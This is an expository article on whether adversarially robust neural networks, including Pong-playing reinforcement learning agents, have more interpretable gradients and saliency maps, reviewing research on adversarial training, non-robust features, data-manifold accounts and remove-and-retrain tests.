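# Does adversarial robustness make reinforcement learning agents easier to interpret?

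## Robustness, interpretability and reinforcement learning agents

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep producing correct outputs when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Interpretability is harder to define, but Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described it as the ability to explain a model, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. Research on image classifiers has linked the two, because robust networks often seem to work in ways that make more sense to people. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, treated this link as a hypothesis that, if confirmed, would ease some worries about trusting neural networks.

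Reinforcement learning trains an agent to act in an environment by trial and error. People usually judge agents by the total reward they collect, which does not show why an agent took a particular action. *STACHE* (2025) presents a method meant to explain individual actions. Easier interpretation would be a welcome side effect of robustness, but far fewer experiments have tested for it in agents than in classifiers.

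### An agent that plays Pong

In the Atari 2600 game Pong, a version of table tennis, the agent moves one paddle and the computer moves the other. At each step the agent can go up, go down or do nothing, and the final score is between −21 and 21 (*An Approach to Partial Observability in Games*, 2021).

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play Pong and six other Atari games from the screen image. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which in their setup is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels. A single frame would show where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The agent never receives the state, which is the full internal condition of the game.

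After each action the agent also receives a reward, a number that here equals the change in score. Winning a point gives +1, losing one gives −1, and most steps give 0. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment $t$ until the game ends at step $T$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, a point the agent wins 40 steps from now adds about 0.67 to the current return.

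A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. It may select one action or give a probability for each. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of two quantities that measure how good a situation is under a policy. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Suppose the ball is heading for the bottom corner and the paddle is in the middle. The Q-value of "down" might be 0.6 and that of "up" −0.5, because going up loses the point.

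The network that Mnih and colleagues trained, a deep Q-network or DQN, takes in the four frames and puts out one estimated Q-value per action. Once trained, it plays by taking the action with the highest estimate. Nobody supplies the correct Q-values during training. The algorithm relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

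Here $Q^*$ stands for the Q-values under the best possible policy and $s'$ for the next state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The algorithm computes the right-hand side from the network's current estimates and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the two sides. Other agents have a network that outputs action probabilities directly (the "actor"), usually together with an estimate of the value function (the "critic").

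### Small changes to the screen

Now suppose someone can tamper with the image on its way from the game to the agent. Call the observation $x$ and the change $\delta$. An adversarial perturbation is a $\delta$ within a stated bound that someone has chosen to make the model's output go wrong. The usual bound is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The $\ell_\infty$ (l-infinity) norm on the left is the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may become brighter or darker by up to $\epsilon$ at the same time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

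Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried this on Pong with a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\nabla_x J$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. The attack brightens a pixel by $\epsilon$ if brightening it raises the loss, and darkens it by $\epsilon$ if darkening it raises the loss. For a classifier, $y$ would be the correct label. An agent has no such label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the action it already favored was correct and changed the image to make that action less likely. In one of their frames, a DQN agent makes a good move on the clean screen but misses the ball on the altered one, although the two images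 are identical after rounding to 8 bits. When they limited the total change instead of the change per pixel, the best attack altered a few pixels a lot and drew a fake ball below the real one.

Invisible changes can do this because their effects add up across many inputs. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights $w_i$, the attack changes each input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction moves the output the same way, for a total shift of $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 inputs.

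Adversarial training is the standard defense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, which for the $\ell_\infty$ bound reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

It reads most easily from the inside out.

- $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on the altered input $x+\delta$, whose correct label is $y$.
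- The $\max$ is the attacker's problem: find the allowed $\delta$ that raises the loss most.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ averages that worst case over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$.
- The $\min$ is the trainer's problem: find weights that keep this average low.

With $\epsilon = 0$, adversarial training becomes ordinary training. For a deep network, nobody can guarantee an exact solution to the inner problem, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent. The attack takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit, and repeats. The trainer then updates the weights on the resulting images as if they were normal data. A model is robust if it was trained this way or by another method to withstand adversarial perturbations, and standard otherwise.

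In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let an adversary show the agent a nearby state $\nu(s)$ in place of the true state $s$, while the game continues from $s$. In Pong, for example, the adversary can shift the ball in the image the agent sees without changing the ball's position in the game. An agent's natural return is its total reward without an attack, and its robust return is its total reward under one. Zhang and colleagues also found that methods from classification do not transfer directly to agents.

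### Gradients, saliency maps and features

The attack above depends on a derivative with respect to pixels, and researchers had already been using a close relative of it to explain networks. The input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to each input value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the fact that near a particular image $I_0$ the score $S_c$ of a class $c$ behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixels:

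$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A small change to a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, moves the score a lot. Arranging the absolute values of these weights in the shape of the image gives a saliency map, an estimate of how much each part of the input matters. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to calculate updates to the network's weights. For the Pong agent, the Q-value of the chosen action replaces the class score.

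Perturbation-based saliency works by experiment. (The perturbations here are not adversarial.) Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the network again, and measured how far its output had moved. Their score for the patch around pixel $(i,j)$ at time $t$ is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

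where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores before the network converts them to probabilities, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the last frame. A blur over the ball smears its pixels and leaves its position uncertain, so if the policy depends on that position the scores should shift. Each patch needs its own run. Greydanus and colleagues sampled every fifth pixel in each direction, which on their 80-by-80 frames comes to 256 runs per map.

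Gradients and blurring measure different things, so the two methods can disagree even when both work correctly. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes in any direction, including changes that would never appear on a real game screen, and Greydanus and colleagues gave this as one reason gradient maps are hard to read. A blur removes information that is already on the screen. It removes nothing from a patch of plain black background, so the patch scores zero even if a ball appearing there would immediately change the agent's action. Blurring can also produce unrealistic screens, since Pong never shows a blurred ball. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, called such edits distortions because they change the pixels but not the state of the game, and put adversarial perturbations in the same category.

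Saliency maps remain a common way to explain agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 32 works that make them. Ten use perturbation, seven use gradients, and fifteen use attention modules, which are parts of a network that weight some regions of the image more than others.

A saliency map shows locations in the input, but not which property the network has picked up there. Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that a model represents internally and can use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) formally defines a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers. Examples include the height of the ball relative to the paddle and a faint weighted sum over thousands of background pixels that happens to correlate with winning. The weighted sum could predict well on clean screens and still reverse under a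 perturbation too small to see, which would make it a non-robust feature.

### What "easier to interpret" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers use "interpretable" to mean different things, often without saying which. Three meanings matter for robust agents.

An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to a person. For example, a saliency map that highlights the ball and the paddle is plausible. The obvious way to test plausibility is to show people two explanations and ask them to pick the better one.

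An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that human judgment cannot test this, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. One partial check is to erase the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information.

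Or an explanation may be useful, meaning it lets someone predict, diagnose or edit the model's behavior. Prediction is the easiest of these to measure. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) had people predict what a model would do on altered inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies a similar test to question-answering models. A predictor guesses the model's answer to a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it, and any improvement counts in the explanation's favor. In Pong, someone might have to predict which way the paddle will move if the ball starts ten pixels lower.

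An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of several saliency methods with that of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines whatever is in a picture, and found some of the images strikingly similar. On a Pong frame, such a filter would outline the ball and both paddles, which a person would expect a good player to watch. But it uses no information about the agent, so its output would be the same for an expert agent as for a network with random weights.

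Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Conversely, a complete printout of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but does not help users.

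### Why work on classifiers does not settle the question

The question is whether training an agent to withstand adversarial perturbations makes it easier to interpret, and in which of these senses. Atrey and colleagues pointed out that an image classifier maps an image to a label, whereas an agent picks a sequence of actions whose effects can interact over long periods. In Pong, a wrong move may have no effect while the ball is traveling away, but the same move just before the ball arrives loses the point. Even a faithful saliency map of one frame can therefore fail to explain the agent's strategy over a whole rally.

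An agent's actions determine what it observes next, and so what it learns from. Mnih and colleagues gave the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left. Its training data will come mostly from the left-hand side until its preferred action changes. Robust and standard Pong agents will therefore generally have learned from different games of Pong, whereas robust and standard classifiers can learn from the same photographs. If the robust agent has cleaner saliency maps, the perturbations may have changed which features its network uses or which screens it encountered. Huang and colleagues noted that even policies for the same task could learn quite different features, depending on how they were initialized and trained, so comparing one agent of each kind provides only weak evidence.

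Gradients are also harder to judge for an agent than for an image classifier. The gradient of a "dog" score can resemble a dog, and people can check whether it does, but no picture corresponds to "move up". A Q-value also depends on everything on the screen that affects future points. Observers tend to check instead whether the map highlights the ball and the paddles, and the edge detector passes that test.

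## Gradients of robust image classifiers

The idea that robustness helps interpretability grew out of comparing the gradients of image classifiers with the photographs themselves.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained standard and robust networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), tiny color photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and animal photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, only rescaling it and clipping extreme values. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the robust networks followed edges and other details that a person would pick out. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned, meaning that they look to people like the object or class concerned.

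Tsipras and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent on test images, letting the changes grow far beyond the bound used in training. For the animal photographs, they allowed changes of up to 0.25 per pixel instead of 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard network produced a noisy copy of the original photograph, while a robust network produced an image with features of another class, which could often pass for a picture of that class. They suggested that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them too will rely on things people can see. They called these experiments "only exploratory".

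Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same procedure in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and turn horses into zebras. To generate a picture of a class, they drew a blurry random image from a normal distribution fitted to that class and then followed the gradient toward a higher class score. On ImageNet, their pictures did better than those of BigGAN, a specialized image generator, on one common quality measure, the Inception Score (259 against 233), but much worse on another, the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). They explained that the Inception Score is higher for pictures that a second classifier labels confidently, which favors pictures made by raising a class score. The classifier they used was only 45% accurate, so a classifier can have good-looking gradients without being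 very accurate.

In the horse-to-zebra experiments, the translation did not work properly with one type of robust classifier. Santurkar and colleagues attributed this to the classifier relying on the background instead of the animal. If they were right, the gradient exposed a shortcut, which is what someone inspecting a model would want a gradient to do.

All these networks had gone through adversarial training, so the effect might have been a quirk of that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, checked a different defense, randomized smoothing. It replaces a network $f$ by its average output over many noisy copies of the input:

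$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is random Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Following the gradient of a smoothed ImageNet classifier again produced images that resembled the target class, although they were often incoherent. A synthesized solar dish, for instance, consisted of several overlapping dishes. With weak noise ($\sigma = 0.25$), the method scattered parts of the target object across the image, and with strong noise ($\sigma = 1$), it tended to produce one whole object.

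So the effect is not unique to adversarial training. But Kaur and colleagues estimated the smoothed networks' gradients by averaging over 20 noisy copies of each image. Similar averaging, called SmoothGrad, is known to clean up the saliency maps of ordinary networks, so some of the improvement may come from the averaging rather than from what the underlying network learned.

### Features people cannot see

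A standard network's gradient may look like noise because it is a poor description of the network, or because it is a good description of a network that uses patterns people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas and colleagues, provides the best evidence for the second explanation.

Take a problem with two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input:

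$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but not reliably on adversarially perturbed ones. Standard training does not discourage a model from using such features, because it rewards the use of anything that predicts the label.

To find out whether real images contain them, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

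1. Train a standard classifier on ordinary images.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
3. Change the image imperceptibly until the classifier outputs "cat".
4. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

A person who learned from this set would call dogs cats, but the new classifier did well on the ordinary test images. When the target classes were random, its accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On the animal photographs, its accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

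With random targets, the visible shapes in the original images don't predict the new labels. But the small changes in step 3 might have strengthened some visible features a little, and the classifier could have learned from those. Ilyas and colleagues ruled this out with a second version, in which every class has one fixed target, so that all dogs become "cat". The visible dog shape then predicts "cat", so a classifier that learned visible shapes would get the ordinary test images wrong. The trained classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the animals, so the imperceptible changes must have contained information about the classes.

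Ilyas and colleagues started from unrelated images and adjusted the pixels until a robust network's last-layer activations matched those for the original training images. The new images contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A classifier trained normally on these images had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network's activations, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

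A noisy gradient can therefore be a faithful explanation. If a network relies on thousands of faint patterns, an explanation that shows a clean picture of a dog's head leaves most of them out. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful while a model depends on such features, and that methods for producing cleaner pictures from standard networks hide part of what those networks use. Robust training differs from these methods because it changes the network itself.

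Non-robust features may not account for all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of perturbations that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of a particular set of weights. A noisy gradient could therefore contain both real patterns and accidents of training, and we can't tell them apart by looking at it.

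### Why faint background pixels drop out

A linear classifier shows how robust training can clean up a gradient. Its score is a weighted sum of pixels, $w\cdot x$. It is right when $y(w\cdot x)$, called the margin, is positive. The worst perturbation costs $\epsilon|w_i|$ per pixel, so the margin that remains is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y(w\cdot x) - \epsilon\|w\|_1$$

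where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose one pixel on the object contributes 1 to the margin per unit of weight, and each of a hundred background pixels contributes 0.02. A classifier that gives every pixel a weight of 1 has a margin of $1 + 100\times 0.02 = 3$ on clean images, and two thirds of it comes from the background. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the attack lowers the margin by $0.05\times 101 = 5.05$ to $-2.05$, so the classifier is wrong.

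Each background pixel adds 0.02 to the margin, but an adversary can use it to subtract 0.05. Setting its weight to zero therefore improves the worst-case margin by 0.03, and a negative weight would be even worse than a positive one. Robust training drops all hundred background pixels and keeps the object pixel, for a worst-case margin of $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. Since the gradient of a linear score is $w$, the saliency map goes from 101 nonzero pixels to one.

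Training keeps any pixel whose contribution exceeds $\epsilon$, whether or not it belongs to the object, so it would also keep a bright watermark that reliably marks one class. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, each background pixel still contributes more than $\epsilon$, and training keeps it. Above $\epsilon = 1$, even the object pixel contributes less than $\epsilon$, and the classifier has no pixels left to use.

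Tsipras and colleagues used a similar arrangement, with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones, to prove that robustness can reduce accuracy. They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training, without adversarial examples, also produced a robust classifier when it used only the well-correlated pixels.

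A deep network is roughly linear near any one image, so the worst allowed perturbation raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Such a penalty tends to make many entries exactly zero.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. In the limit where the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, training selects a classifier that has the lowest possible loss and, among such classifiers, minimizes the average $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training and does not extend to deep networks.

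Their experiments did use deep networks, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As the training bound grew, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradients fell and a larger share of their entries lay near zero. Hoyer sparsity also rose. Unlike the share of near-zero entries, it does not change when every entry shrinks by the same factor, so uniform shrinkage cannot explain its rise. On CIFAR-10, gradients became sparser even at small bounds that barely affected accuracy.

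Sparsity is only part of the explanation, because it depends on the kind of attack. An $\ell_2$ bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. For a linear classifier, the penalty becomes $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, which shrinks weights without setting the small ones to zero. Consistent with this, Lunk and colleagues found that $\ell_2$ training did not increase Hoyer sparsity. Yet Tsipras and colleagues, and Santurkar and colleagues, got recognizable images from networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks.

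Ilyas and colleagues offer a different mechanism for the $\ell_2$ case. They model two classes as Gaussian clouds with opposite averages, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. The best standard classifier has the gradient $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Dividing by the spread puts great weight on directions in which images hardly vary, even if the classes differ there only slightly. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks mixes some uniform spread into the classifier's estimate of $\Sigma$, which reduces these extreme weights. In the worst case over possible class averages, the gradient then points more nearly along the line between the averages, so it looks more like the difference between the two classes.

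### Distance to the decision boundary

A third account is purely geometric. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, defined the robustness of a classifier at an image as the Euclidean distance to the nearest point where its answer changes. For a linear score with weights $z$ and no constant term, that distance is

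$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. They called the same quantity alignment when using it to describe how closely a saliency map resembles its image. In this simple case robustness and alignment are the same number, and the most robust classifier for a given image is one whose gradient is a scaled copy of it.

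They then trained networks to different levels of robustness on MNIST and ImageNet. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, but within one network the two were not visibly correlated across individual images. On MNIST that correlation was strong, though median alignment stopped rising once the networks became very robust.

Etmann and colleagues traced the differences to how far each network departs from the linear case. For common types of network, the score splits exactly into a part that behaves like $\langle x, \nabla\Psi\rangle$, where $\Psi$ is the class score, and a remainder from the network's constant terms. On ImageNet, the first part's share of the score grew as robustness increased. A network's robustness on average, or even at a particular image, is therefore a poor predictor of whether the saliency map for that image will be clear.

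Alignment is also an odd proxy for interpretability. A saliency map that copied the input image would get the highest possible score, regardless of how the network used the image. Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector to give a similar warning, and Etmann and colleagues cautioned against equating alignment with interpretability. A network might rely on the absence of a stroke on a black background, but the pixels there have a value of zero and so add nothing to the inner product.

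### Along and off the data manifold

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images occupy a much smaller region of the space of possible images, and researchers picture this region as a curved surface called the data manifold. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, for example by changing the shape of a dog's ear, while moving off it adds something that natural images do not contain.

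Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argued that gradients look sensible when they point along this surface. At any image the gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, $\nabla f = \nabla^{\text{on}} f + \nabla^{\text{off}} f$. Add a little random noise $u$ to the image and the output changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$. Comparing the effect of the noise's off-surface part, $u_{\text{off}}$, with the effect of all of it gives

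$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The left ratio is small when a network is much less sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise in general, and the right ratio is small when the gradient lies almost entirely along the surface. So for very small noise, off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are the same property.

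Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction alike, so the penalty alone doesn't explain this property. Srinivas and colleagues pointed to the other half of the training objective, which is to classify the training images correctly. This requires a classifier to react to changes along the manifold, such as those that turn a cat into a dog, but reacting to changes off the manifold doesn't improve its accuracy on those images. The classifier can therefore become more robust with the least loss of accuracy by reducing its off-manifold sensitivity first.

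They tested the idea with networks trained on CIFAR-10 by several methods and at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity to noise off the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity to noise along it stayed about level. Past a certain point, sensitivity to noise along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

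Srinivas and colleagues measured perceptual alignment without asking people by comparing each gradient with one from a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which pixel changes would make an image more typical. They made the comparison with an automatic score known to track human judgments of similarity. Alignment rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. They found the same decline in excessively robust networks on small ImageNet pictures.

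The decline occurs because training first removes a network's sensitivity to off-manifold changes. Once little of that sensitivity is left, the network can become more robust only by losing sensitivity to changes that distinguish one class from another. In the linear example, this happens when $\epsilon$ exceeds 1 and the model stops using the object pixel too. Using robustness to make a model more readable therefore requires finding the right amount, and the strongest setting is probably too strong.

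This account is hard to reconcile with the work on non-robust features. In the relabeling experiment, imperceptible patterns carried real information about the classes, so a network that stops using them should lose accuracy from the start. Srinivas and colleagues say a network can lose off-manifold sensitivity without losing accuracy. The two may be compatible if an autoencoder discards faint patterns when it compresses an image, because the experiment by Srinivas and colleagues would then have counted useful but faint patterns as off-manifold. They did not prove that robust training must lead to off-manifold robustness, and they presented their case for it as empirical.

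Their theory also allows for parts of an image that are natural but irrelevant to the label, such as the grass behind a dog when every animal appears on grass. They proved that the gradient of the best possible classifier covers only the informative part of the image, not these distractors. To test this, they added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

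When the whole image is informative, even the best classifier's gradient will highlight all of it. The same should be true of Q-value gradients, since Q-values depend on everything on the screen that affects future points.

### Training the gradient directly

If robust training works by changing the gradient, one could skip the attacks and train on the gradient itself. Gradient regularization adds the squared size of the input gradient to the loss:

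$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes steep gradients. Computing an update requires differentiating a gradient, so an older name for the method is double backpropagation. Etmann and colleagues used this method to train their networks of varying robustness.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed input gradient regularization as a way to improve both robustness and interpretability. Their regularized networks stayed considerably more accurate than the comparison networks on adversarial examples made to fool other models. They also showed human subjects images made to fool the regularized networks, and found that these images "fool humans as well". For digits and other characters, the images tended to look like the attacker's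 target class.

This agreement between people and the network is unusual but fairly good evidence of interpretability, because a person who reads the altered digit as a 3 can predict the network's answer without a saliency map. However, the evidence covers only images built to cause an error. It doesn't show whether a person could predict the network's behavior on ordinary images or read its gradients correctly.

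According to a summary by Srinivas and colleagues, training a network so that its gradients approximately align with perception can also make it more robust. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Noack, Ahern and colleagues trained networks to have interpretable gradients and found that they became more robust. Roy Ganz, Bahjat Kawar and Michael Elad reached a similar result in 2022.

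If each property tends to bring the other, the link is unlikely to be a coincidence of one training method. But it is easy to misread results of this kind, as a penalty that Etmann and colleagues suggested for future work shows:

$$\lambda\big(\|x\|^2\,\|\nabla\Psi\|^2 - \langle x,\nabla\Psi\rangle^2\big)$$

This penalty is zero when the gradient points in the same direction as the image, so minimizing it encourages alignment. It is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so training can reduce it just by shrinking the gradient. Small gradients make a network robust regardless of their direction. Etmann and colleagues warned that the effects of alignment and gradient size would need to be carefully separated. The same warning applies to any method that shapes and shrinks gradients at the same time.

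### Do the highlighted pixels matter?

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, but people take a saliency map to mean that the bright pixels matter more to the decision than the dark ones. Deletion tests check this by blanking out the bright pixels and measuring whether accuracy falls. However, the blanked-out images are unlike those the network was trained on, so accuracy might fall for that reason alone.

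Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced the remove-and-retrain test, which blanks the pixels that an interpretability method ranks as most important in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images. If accuracy hardly drops, the deleted pixels were not important. In this test, the gradients of standard networks identified important pixels no better than random choice. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) applied remove-and-retrain tests to robust networks and conjectured that adversarial training makes gradients align more closely with the data manifold.

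Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the comparison sharper. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size and built two datasets, one that kept only the top $k$ percent of pixels and one that kept only the bottom $k$ percent. Then they trained a new network on each:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

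A positive score means that pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small gradients, and a negative score means the reverse. A random ranking gives a score of zero on average. Shah and colleagues computed the score on four image datasets, for values of $k$ from 5 to 100 percent, and averaged it over five runs.

Among standard networks, a small one trained on photographs of house numbers passed, but in other cases the gradients failed badly. Networks trained against either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks passed consistently. This is stronger evidence than attractive pictures because the score doesn't depend on human judgment.

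Shah and colleagues acknowledged that remove-and-retrain measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. So they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image an accurate classifier has to use. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class. The other always contains the same pattern, a square with two diagonals, which carries no information about the class.

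On these images, the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues called the standard networks' error "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that it occurs in standard networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

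Feature leakage could matter a lot for agents. The ball in Pong moves around the screen like the digit moves between blocks, so a standard agent's gradient might highlight places where the ball often is instead of where it is now. Someone reading that gradient map could conclude that the agent was responding to empty space. Results on BlockMNIST don't establish whether robust training would fix this in an agent, because BlockMNIST networks learn from fixed images with correct labels.

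Another problem, for robust and standard classifiers alike, is that the gradient of a single class score can in principle look like almost anything. Adding the same function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient but leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a robust classifier to guide image generation, partly on the grounds that adversarial training prevents arbitrary manipulation of gradients. Adversarial training does not prevent this manipulation, because the probabilities stay the same on attacked images too.

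The difference between two class scores does not have this problem, and Etmann and colleagues noted that such differences carry the information about the decision. For an agent that chooses actions by their Q-values, the natural counterpart is the gradient of the difference between two actions' Q-values, which leaves out anything that raises or lowers every action's Q-value by the same amount.

### Recent tests on saliency maps

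By 2026 some researchers were using robust classifiers for their gradients, with little interest in attacks. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* does this, as does *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which uses robust ImageNet networks to find realistic changes to an image that would change a classifier's answer. These uses only require gradients that produce good images. It is harder for gradients to explain the network's decisions, and the latest direct evidence on whether they do is less favorable.

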